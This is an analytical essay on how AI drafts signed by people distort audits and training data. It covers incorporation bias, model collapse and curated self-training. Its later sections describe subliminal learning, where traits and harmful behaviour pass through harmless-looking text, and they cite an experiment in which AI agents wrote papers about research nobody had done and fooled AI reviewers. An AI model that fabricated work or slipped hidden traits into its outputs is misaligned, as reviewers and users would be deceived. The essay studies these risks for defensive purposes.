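Suppose an AI and an official each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%

Now suppose the official copies the AI's draft in 60% of cases and decides the rest alone. They always agree in the copied cases, so overall agreement rises to

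0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 74.5% = 89.8%

An auditor who treats the signed records as the truth will report that the AI is 89.8% accurate, when the AI and the records are each right only 85% of the time. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

| | Signed record right | Signed record wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 799 | 51 |
| **AI wrong** | 51 | 99 |

The AI makes 150 errors, but the auditor can see only the 102 cases where the record differs from the draft. In half of those, the AI was right and the official was wrong, so they include only 51 of the AI's errors. The other 99 look like correct answers because an official signed them.

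The score also doesn't depend on how good the AI is. If officials kept copying 60% of drafts from a program that tossed a coin, the auditor would report an accuracy of 80% (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%).

The estimate gets even worse if auditors save time with a common shortcut, having an expert recheck only the cases where the AI and the record disagree. If the expert is always right, the auditor now correctly credits the AI with 51 of the 102 disagreements but still never checks the 99 shared errors, so the reported accuracy rises to 94.9%. If officials had never copied the AI, there would have been only about 22 shared errors, and the same shortcut would have given 87.3%.

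The example assumes that officials are as likely to copy a wrong draft as a right one. If they reject wrong drafts more often than right ones, fewer errors stay hidden and the records become more accurate than the AI's drafts.

### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers have long known this problem as incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study helps to determine the reference standard it is judged against. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates it with a study of whether hand X-rays can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-rays when they decide whether to operate, so the X-rays partly predict their own influence on that decision. The paper finds the same fault in three studies of how police recognise drug impairment, where a sobriety test was both part of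 the method and the standard for judging it.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that incorporation bias makes a test look more accurate than it is. It distinguishes this from diagnostic review bias, in which the people who set the standard know the test's result and search the evidence differently because of it. A signer who copies a draft causes incorporation bias, while one whose own reading shifts towards the draft causes something closer to diagnostic review bias. The paper also notes that errors in the standard can bias the result either way, depending on whether the test tends to make the same errors. In the example above, the AI scored 74.5% when the officials' errors were independent of its own and 89.8% when officials copied many of its errors.

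Researchers have published several evaluations of AI with this kind of problem:

- **Brain scans.** In the Salzburg study, two radiologists set the standard for 495 scans with full access to the software's findings. The software caught 95.9% of the bleeds they identified.
- **Mouth lesions.** Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, had three specialists review photographs from 602 people in Taiwan. The specialists could see whether the AI had marked each finding green, yellow or red.
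- **Pets' X-rays.** Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in a commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise a study in which the AI's own answer counted towards the consensus. If four radiologists split evenly on a finding, the AI's vote would have decided which answer was correct.

The experts in the first two studies overruled many of the software's alarms. The Salzburg radiologists rejected 46, and the specialists in Taiwan confirmed only 12 of 68 red flags. Missed cases are a bigger concern, because an expert who sees a green mark may look less carefully. The Taiwanese specialists found four high-risk lesions that the AI hadn't marked red, so its detection rate was 12 out of 16, or 75%. If they had overlooked four more, the true rate would be 12 out of 20, or 60%. The researchers call their standard unblinded and recommend blinded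 studies.

The Salzburg study also concludes that radiologists were more accurate overall than the AI. But those radiologists could consult the AI, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate they would have been without it.

An AI and a person can make the same error without either copying the other, and the error can go unnoticed. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* used radiology reports as the correct answers for 2,960 brain scans. One radiologist, who knew both results, rechecked the scans on which the AI and the reports disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed bleeds that both the AI and the original radiologist overlooked.

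### Human records were never a clean standard

People made plenty of mistakes before AI. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate clinical AI, points out that medical labels often come from imperfect tests and experts who disagree, and that an AI can look accurate because it reproduces an old bias.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of standard can matter. The researchers had 51 secondary-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against labels from the public collection that had also supplied the AI's training labels. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the images without seeing the old labels or the AI's answers. This panel considered 23 of the 50 images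 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, accuracy against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance.

The blinded panel was also an imperfect standard, because its members agreed on the exact grade only slightly more often than chance before discussing the images (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Having fewer images may also explain part of the smaller gain. The study is better evidence that ambiguous cases can determine the result than that the panel was right and the public labels were wrong.

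The numerical example also partly supports the reply. If officials never copied, the auditor would report an accuracy of 74.5% for an AI that is right 85% of the time, which is further from the truth than 89.8%. At a copying rate of about 41%, the two distortions would cancel out and the auditor would report 85%.

But independent human errors are much easier to correct for than copied ones. An auditor who knows that officials working alone are right 85% of the time can calculate the AI's accuracy from the 74.5% agreement: (0.745 − 0.15) ÷ 0.7 = 0.85. Once officials copy drafts, the auditor also needs to know how often they copy, which the signed records don't show. When officials work alone, more of the AI's errors also show up as disagreements that someone can investigate.

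### Several signatures, one source

Auditors and judges reasonably trust a conclusion more when several people reach it separately. Suppose three signed documents about one case agree on a yes-or-no question, and each signer is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong, given that they agree, is about 0.5%. If all three copied the same AI draft, the chance is 15%. If each signer independently had a 60% probability of copying the draft, the chance is 5.7%, about ten times the figure for independent errors.

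Similarly, the annotators in Schroeder's experiment agreed unanimously more often when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues warn researchers not to treat such agreement as a sign of reliability unless they have reason to think the model's interpretation is better than people's.

Using different models helps only partly. In the same experiment, GPT-4's labels agreed more with Llama's than either model's did with those of unassisted people. The models may have been right where people weren't, but they may also have made the same mistakes.

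Courts rely on opposing sides being independent when they let them test each other's claims. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI to argue a case, as Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*. Opposing lawyers' arguments will differ because they give their chatbots opposite instructions, but if both chatbots overlook the same precedent, the judge may never hear of it.

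An AI summary for the reviewer adds another shared source. If the draft of the cough patient's note leaves out the tablet, and so does the referral letter based on it, no summary of those two documents can restore it. If a third document mentions the tablet, the summary may still omit it, since a model that once left the detail out as unimportant may do so again. The reviewer would then see three signatures and a consistent story. This is a practical concern, because many of the ICML area chairs who used AI had it combine the reviews.

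When AI writes both the submission and the review, work that only looks sound can also pass. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about research that nobody had carried out. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. The researchers designed the papers to fool the reviewers, so the figure is not an estimate of how often real conferences accept such papers.

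### What the remedies reveal and cost

Keeping the first draft is the easiest remedy. Without it, an auditor can't even count how often the signed answer differs from the AI's. Liu, Wang and their co-authors also cite an audit of AI-written research in which checkers recognised flaws with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% when they also had files from the research process. That was a constructed test, and the result may not hold for rulings, but it suggests that many flaws are hard to detect from the finished text alone.

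Drafts help only people who can see them. US agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but Atkinson and O'Bryan note that defence and intelligence uses are exempt and that government auditors have found the lists incomplete or inaccurate. People without access to drafts have to rely on AI detectors, which are little help with a single decision.

Stored drafts still leave the 99 shared errors hidden. To estimate how often officials copy, an office can have them decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's draft, while the AI writes one anyway. Suppose the office in the example handles 10,000 cases a year and picks 500. Officials should agree with the hidden drafts in about 74.5% of the sample, compared with 89.8% elsewhere. The auditor can then calculate the copying rate:

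(0.898 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 60%

With a sample of 500, the estimate could plausibly be from 53% to 65%. If each case takes 12 minutes longer without a draft, the sample adds 100 hours of work a year. If the drafts are good, the people whose cases are in the sample may also get worse decisions without them.

Auditors can't tell from the sample how accurate the AI is. Agreement of 74.5% fits an AI and officials who are both right 85% of the time, but also a perfect AI and officials who are right 74.5% of the time. The officials' skill may also change. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and afterwards in 22.4% of those they did without AI. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the decline, but the result is a good reason to take a first sample before introducing the software. Otherwise,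 every sample may measure people who have grown used to its help.

Some hospitals have compared whole periods with and without AI, as in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of brain scans in Poitiers, France. This is easier to organise than a random sample, but patients and staff may change between periods. Researchers can also use a placebo, as in *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, where radiologists get either a real AI or a sham version without knowing which. This separates the value of the AI's answers from the effect of working with AI at all, but an office could hardly give sham advice on real people's claims.

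Blind second decisions provide some of the missing information about accuracy. Another official decides each of the 500 sample cases without seeing the draft or the first official's answer. If all three sets of errors are independent, and each party is equally accurate on cases where the answer is yes and where it is no, then

AI accuracy = ½ + ½ × √[(2*A* − 1)(2*B* − 1) ÷ (2*H* − 1)]

where *A* and *B* are the AI's rates of agreement with each official, and *H* is the officials' rate of agreement with each other. In the example all three are 0.745, and the formula gives 85%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to any case.

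Independence is a strong assumption, because some cases are hard for everyone. If the two officials tend to make the same mistakes and agree 80% of the time, the formula gives only 82%. If the AI has learned the officials' typical mistakes from their old decisions and agrees with each of them 80% of the time, the formula gives 93%. Making a second decision in 500 cases would also take 250 hours, at 30 minutes per case. A judge who makes the second decision from a transcript also can't see how a witness behaved.

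In *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Integrated into the Clinical Workflow*, two radiologists assessed each brain scan independently and then looked again only at the scans they disagreed on. This is much safer than rechecking only the cases where people disagree with an AI whose answers they have seen, but it still misses errors that both radiologists make.

Tracking how often signers override the AI takes little extra work once the office stores drafts, but the trend is hard to interpret. In the example, officials override 10.2% of drafts. If the rate falls to about 7.7%, officials may be copying 70% of drafts instead of 60%, or the AI's accuracy may have risen from 85% to 94%. Only the second change is an improvement. Auditors can distinguish the two using the no-AI sample, where agreement would stay at 74.5% if officials were copying more and rise to about 81% if the AI had improved.

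A better test or later events can sometimes settle who was right without another opinion. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compared an AI's reading of chest X-rays with much more detailed CT scans from the same time. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, researchers counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which takes years and good registries. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that only seven of 13 studies had linked women with negative results to a cancer registry. For many rulings and benefit decisions, no later event will show who was right.

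## What happens when models are trained on human-endorsed text

Signed records are attractive training data for language models because a qualified person has approved each one and it usually looks like that person's own work. Human-endorsed text is any text that a person approved or signed, whatever its origin. Some of it reaches developers through the web, where courts and governments publish rulings and reports. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospitals' notes also become training data for medical models, and cites a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had built generative AI into their clinical work.

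Developers who collect text from the web already collect a lot of AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. It was also lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Developers can therefore reduce the share of AI text by choosing sources carefully, but they can't eliminate it this way.

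### What a label filter leaves in

Suppose a developer has 100 documents of equal length. Thirty are labeled as AI-written. Another 40 are signed records that started as AI drafts, and 90% of their final text comes from those drafts. People wrote the other 30 without AI. The AI's share of the text is (30 + 40 × 0.9) ÷ 100 = 66%.

The developer wants human text and removes the 30 labelled documents. The other 70 all have a person's name on them, but the AI's share is still

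(40 × 0.9) ÷ 70 = 51%

A detector would catch some of the 40 signed drafts, though editing makes them harder to detect. If the signers' institutions had stored the original drafts, the developer could remove all 40 signed versions and train on the 30 documents that people wrote alone. That would also remove four documents' worth of the signers' own words, including their corrections. It might be better to keep the signed records, use the original drafts to find the corrected passages, and give those passages more weight in training.

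### Model collapse and the case for keeping real data

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", which can happen when each model learns from the output of the one before. The output first loses rare content, and later most of its variety.

Chance alone can make rare content disappear. Suppose one clinical note in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new notes. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none do, and the next model trains only on those notes, it can't learn that the disease exists, and neither can any model after it. After five generations, the probability that the disease has disappeared is about 73%. Common diseases last much longer, so the notes may still look normal to someone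 who reads a few of them. Real models also make mistakes, which add to the loss.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model and Wikipedia text. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When every generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse.

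The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), builds on that second result. It argues that in practice developers add new text to what they already have instead of replacing it. The team trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

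They also prove a version of this for a simple linear model. If data are replaced, each generation adds one unit of error, so ten generations add ten units. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds only about 1/*i*² units, because its output is a small part of a growing collection. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many generations follow.

The experiments call for caution for two reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the language experiment had no human text to preserve. And when the researchers repeated it with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the damage but didn't stop it. The later models still varied the faces by gender, but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. Rare diagnoses could disappear from medical records in the same way.

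As of 2026, researchers broadly agree that models collapse if they train only on AI output. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that this is inevitable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves it for a simple statistical model, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

Researchers disagree more about mixtures of real and AI data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% AI data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. Neither result contradicts Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count only steadily growing error as collapse, because a model can avoid that and still be worse than it would have been with clean data. *Position* (2025) examines this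 confusion over terms and calculates that in one simple model total collapse would take trillions of generations, although variety declines along the way.

Some AI text may even help models. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), researchers used a detector's predictions to choose which texts two small models would train on more often. The models did better with equal amounts of human and AI text than with the human text alone.

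Hospitals and courts normally keep their old files, so older human-written records remain available for training. But developers may prefer recent records because treatments and laws change, and a model trained only on the last three years of records would not benefit from human-written notes from 2015.

### An experiment with clinical text and images

He and colleagues ran the most detailed test on medical data. They used 216,307 reports on chest X-rays, 790 mixed clinical notes, 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients, 9,464 discharge summaries for training, and two smaller sets of X-ray images. The language models ranged from GPT-2 to Qwen3-8B, which is about 65 times as large.

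In each experiment, the researchers trained a model on real data and had it generate a synthetic dataset. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on the synthetic data and had it generate the next dataset. They repeated this for four generations. Because they used a fresh copy each time, any decline had to come from the data and not from repeated training of the same model.

The table shows the results for the 790 mixed notes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real notes. A perplexity of 17 means the model predicts the next word about as well as a random guess among 17 equally likely words.

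| Generation | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (real notes) | 656 | 17 |
| 1 | 464 | 81 |
| 2 | 379 | 214 |
| 3 | 303 | 440 |
| 4 | 222 | 787 |

The vocabulary of the X-ray reports shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. In the analysed sample of fourth-generation reports, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared, but common findings such as pneumonia still did.

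The vocabulary of the glaucoma notes more than tripled, but most of the new words were irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer. A hospital that monitored only the variety of words would have seen an improvement and missed the problem.

In one test, working from real images did not keep a model's reports accurate when each generation trained on its predecessor's reports. The model wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. By the fourth generation, the share of unique reports had fallen from 96.2% to 0.9%. The rate at which the model reported "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The share of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) it detected fell from 83% to almost zero.

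Some of these results are inconsistent. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of reports that mention it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, even though 95.2% of reports also supposedly classify the lungs as normal. The other findings don't depend on the pneumothorax results, but the inconsistency is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

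Image generators also lost variety. After four generations, 70% of the patients in their artificial X-rays appeared to be men, up from 53%.

In a further experiment with 5,000 X-ray reports, the fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports, meaning it was almost certain of every word, but 211.5 on real reports. The researchers call this result false confidence. A developer who tested the model on text like its training data would think it was excellent.

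### Adding real data and filtering the rest

He and colleagues used the same 5,000-report experiment to test three remedies. The first was to replace some of the synthetic reports in every generation with real ones.

| Real reports in the training data | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

The model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4, so by this measure even 25% real data prevented most of the damage. The researchers nevertheless suggest that at least 50% to 75% may be necessary, and the lack of variety in the generated reports is a good reason to be cautious. In their filtering test, the model with 25% real data was much better at predicting real reports than at generating its own, which used only 43 different words.

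Filtering improved this somewhat. The researchers kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and added the most unusual real reports. With the same 25% of real data, vocabulary rose from 43 to 93 words, while perplexity barely changed. Choosing unusual real reports is important because filtering alone can't restore a finding that no longer appears in the synthetic ones.

Simply generating more synthetic reports made things worse. With 25,000 in the last generation instead of 5,000, perplexity on real reports was 346.6.

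### How notes that doctors have edited would differ

The main experiments tested an extreme case, in which nobody edited the synthetic text before the next model was trained on it. Signed clinical notes differ in several ways, including that an AI scribe starts from a new conversation with a real patient, which can bring rare diseases back into the data. The text-only X-ray model generated reports about no patient in particular. The experiment with real X-rays is closer to a scribe's situation, but the model still collapsed, which shows that new information doesn't help if the model learns to ignore it.

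Doctors also correct their drafts. At the University of California, Davis, they changed only about 9% of the words in the median note, so their signed notes resemble synthetic data in their wording. But most edits in the study at Irvine involved clinical facts, and changing a few words can restore a missing diagnosis. We don't know how much such corrections would slow a collapse, because He and colleagues did not train a model on edited text.

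Two doctors edited 100 discharge summaries to make them acceptable, without being told which model had written each one. Their edits amounted to 56.8% of the text for summaries by the model trained on real ones, and 87.6% for summaries by the last two generations of models. Even the best of these models was apparently much less useful than the scribe at Davis, although the tasks differ.

The doctors in this evaluation rewrote nearly everything that was bad, which seems to support the hope that human review will keep bad text out of the data. He and colleagues argue that the evaluation undermines that hope. Their worry about hurried signers is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from elsewhere, such as the primary care physicians who missed two-thirds of the planted errors.

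### Training on what people approve

Approval can do more than slow a decline, because it also steers what later models write. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out how. In their theory, a model produces *K* outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Every possible output *x* has an appeal *q*(*x*). If one output has twice the appeal of another, people who see both choose it twice as often. When *K* is large, the update rule is

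*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) × *q*(*x*) ÷ (average *q* in generation *t*)

where *p*ₜ(*x*) is the probability that generation *t* produces *x*. Outputs with above-average appeal become more common, and the rest become rarer.

For example, half of a scribe's drafts might give one confident diagnosis, while the other half also mention an alternative. If busy doctors find the confident drafts twice as appealing, the odds against the drafts with an alternative double every generation. Their share falls from 50% to 33%, 20%, 11%, 6% and 3%, even though nobody decided that notes should stop mentioning alternatives. If doctors compared only two drafts at a time, the share would fall only to 42% in the first generation.

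Ferbach and colleagues also prove how much the approved quality improves:

average *q* next time ≥ average *q* now + (*K* − 1)/*K* × (variance of *q*) ÷ (highest *q*)

The variance measures how much the outputs differ in appeal. Higher variance makes the average appeal rise faster, but the rise also reduces the variance. In the long run, the average reaches the highest possible value and the variance falls to zero. Differences unrelated to appeal can survive in this theory.

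In practice, the qualities people select for are often related to subject matter. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures of ten kinds of object, such as planes and animals. They kept the pictures that a classifier recognised with the most confidence, regardless of the kind of object shown. Some kinds still became much more common than others, presumably because they were easier to recognise. Similarly, if doctors prefer drafts that are quick to check, simple cases could gradually crowd out complicated ones.

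Real data limit this effect too. When two-thirds of the training pictures were real, the ten kinds stayed about equally common while the approved quality still improved. In the scribe example, if half of each generation's training notes came from the original mix, the share of notes mentioning an alternative would settle at about 36% instead of disappearing.

The theory guarantees that a model stays close to the original data only if selected AI outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, where *K* is the number of drafts to choose from. With two drafts, that means less than half. The developer who removed the labelled documents ended up with 51% AI text, so the guarantee wouldn't apply even if the signers had chosen between two drafts, though the model might still stay close to the original data.

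### Approval that removes errors and approval that passes them

Most signers see only one draft. The same rule applies to them if *q* is redefined as the probability that they approve a draft of a given kind. If they approve everything, *q* is the same for all drafts and cancels out, so the next model learns from unselected AI text, just as it would if nobody had signed it.

Corrections need a different calculation. As a rough model, suppose the next generation reproduces the errors in its training records and adds new ones of its own:

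next error rate = miss rate × current error rate + new errors

Suppose new errors affect 5% of drafts. If signers miss 10% of errors, the share of drafts with an error settles at 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or 5.6%. If they miss two-thirds, it settles at 15%. If they never notice a certain type of error, it becomes five percentage points more common with every generation, at least until it is hard to miss. Omissions are the most likely errors to go unnoticed. If a model is trained on thousands of signed notes that leave out the blood-pressure tablet, nothing in those notes shows that the tablet belonged there.

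This is a simplification, since a new model may be better than the last for other reasons, and most training sets include older human records. Still, it shows why a signature alone is weak evidence of a record's value as training data. That value depends on how often signers catch the errors that the model tends to make. A developer can't estimate how often they do from the model's accuracy on signed records, because errors copied into those records inflate the accuracy.

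Approval can also do harm if people select for the wrong things. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studied image generators when an attacker had manipulated some of the choices, and found that adding a limited amount of real data wasn't enough to repair the damage. Even without an attacker, a workplace that rewards speed could distort what signers approve.

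Ferbach and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, which adds a risk that both drift away from where they started. Changing preferences seem realistic for signers, since writing with an opinionated assistant can change people's views. A doctor who has read AI notes for five years may come to think that a good note looks like an AI note.

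### Annotators who use AI themselves

Developers also pay people to write examples, label data and compare answers, and often treat this work as the human standard. But the workers can use AI too. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk one dollar each to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They received 46 usable summaries from around 1 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out.

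The researchers trained a detector on human summaries from an earlier study and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It classified 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46%) as AI-generated, or 15 (33%) with a stricter threshold. The researchers also logged keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five summaries entirely in the text box. The detector classified all five as human. Most of the summaries it flagged had little text in common with the original abstract, which suggests workers had pasted them from somewhere else.

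With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The task was also tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of work. The group's follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), also covers ways to prevent such use. A ban may not be enough, since some ICML reviewers admitted breaking theirs.

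Schroeder and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can influence annotators' labels even when the annotators don't cheat. A platform could accurately call labels that follow GPT-4's suggestions human-reviewed, but a model trained on them would learn largely from GPT-4.

Comparisons between answers may be the case most sensitive to AI-originated content. If annotators use a chatbot to decide which of two answers is better, the appeal *q* in Ferbach's theory becomes the chatbot's preference. The developer would then be training a model to satisfy another model's preferences while believing they were human preferences.

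### Traits that pass through harmless text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from text whose content has nothing to do with it, which they call subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. That copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful behaviour spread through numbers in the same way.

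Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are closer to records. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved a certain animal, such as dolphins, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects like how microscopes work. Another model checked that every paraphrase kept the meaning. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 paraphrases from the dolphin-loving model chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was 11 points for eagles, two to three for elephants and wolves, and not clearly different from zero for owls. Even paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points.

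If this happened with records, a reviewer could check every sentence of a draft and find nothing wrong, because the trait is in the choice of words and not in what they mean. But the effect depends on several conditions:

- **Related models.** It is most consistent when both models come from the same original. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between different models if the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects.
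- **Training method.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models trained with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model.
- **Matching instructions.** In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, 50.4% of a model's answers mentioned wolves when it had the same standing instructions as in training. Without those instructions the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training.
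- **Task.** *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new tasks, but with mixed results for summaries, which are probably the closest to clinical notes. A preference for whales passed on almost every time, and one for giraffes not at all.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. That conclusion may be too general, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works.

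None of these experiments used text that people had edited. Other researchers traced the effect in number sequences to the places where the two models would have chosen differently, and the effect disappeared when they excluded those places from training. A signer's edits could therefore weaken the effect by replacing some of the words at such places, but the signer wouldn't know which words to replace. If a doctor changes 9% of a note, most of those words probably remain.

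Large models that train on text from many sources don't meet most of these conditions. A hospital that uses LoRA to fine-tune its AI scribe on its own signed notes could meet nearly all of them, since the same model would write the drafts and learn from them under the same instructions. A trait passed on this way could be harmless, like a preference for an animal, but a tendency to play down symptoms might do harm. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training text came from and testing the model that wrote it for unwanted traits. The hospital can do both only if it knows which notes started as AI drafts and which model wrote those drafts.
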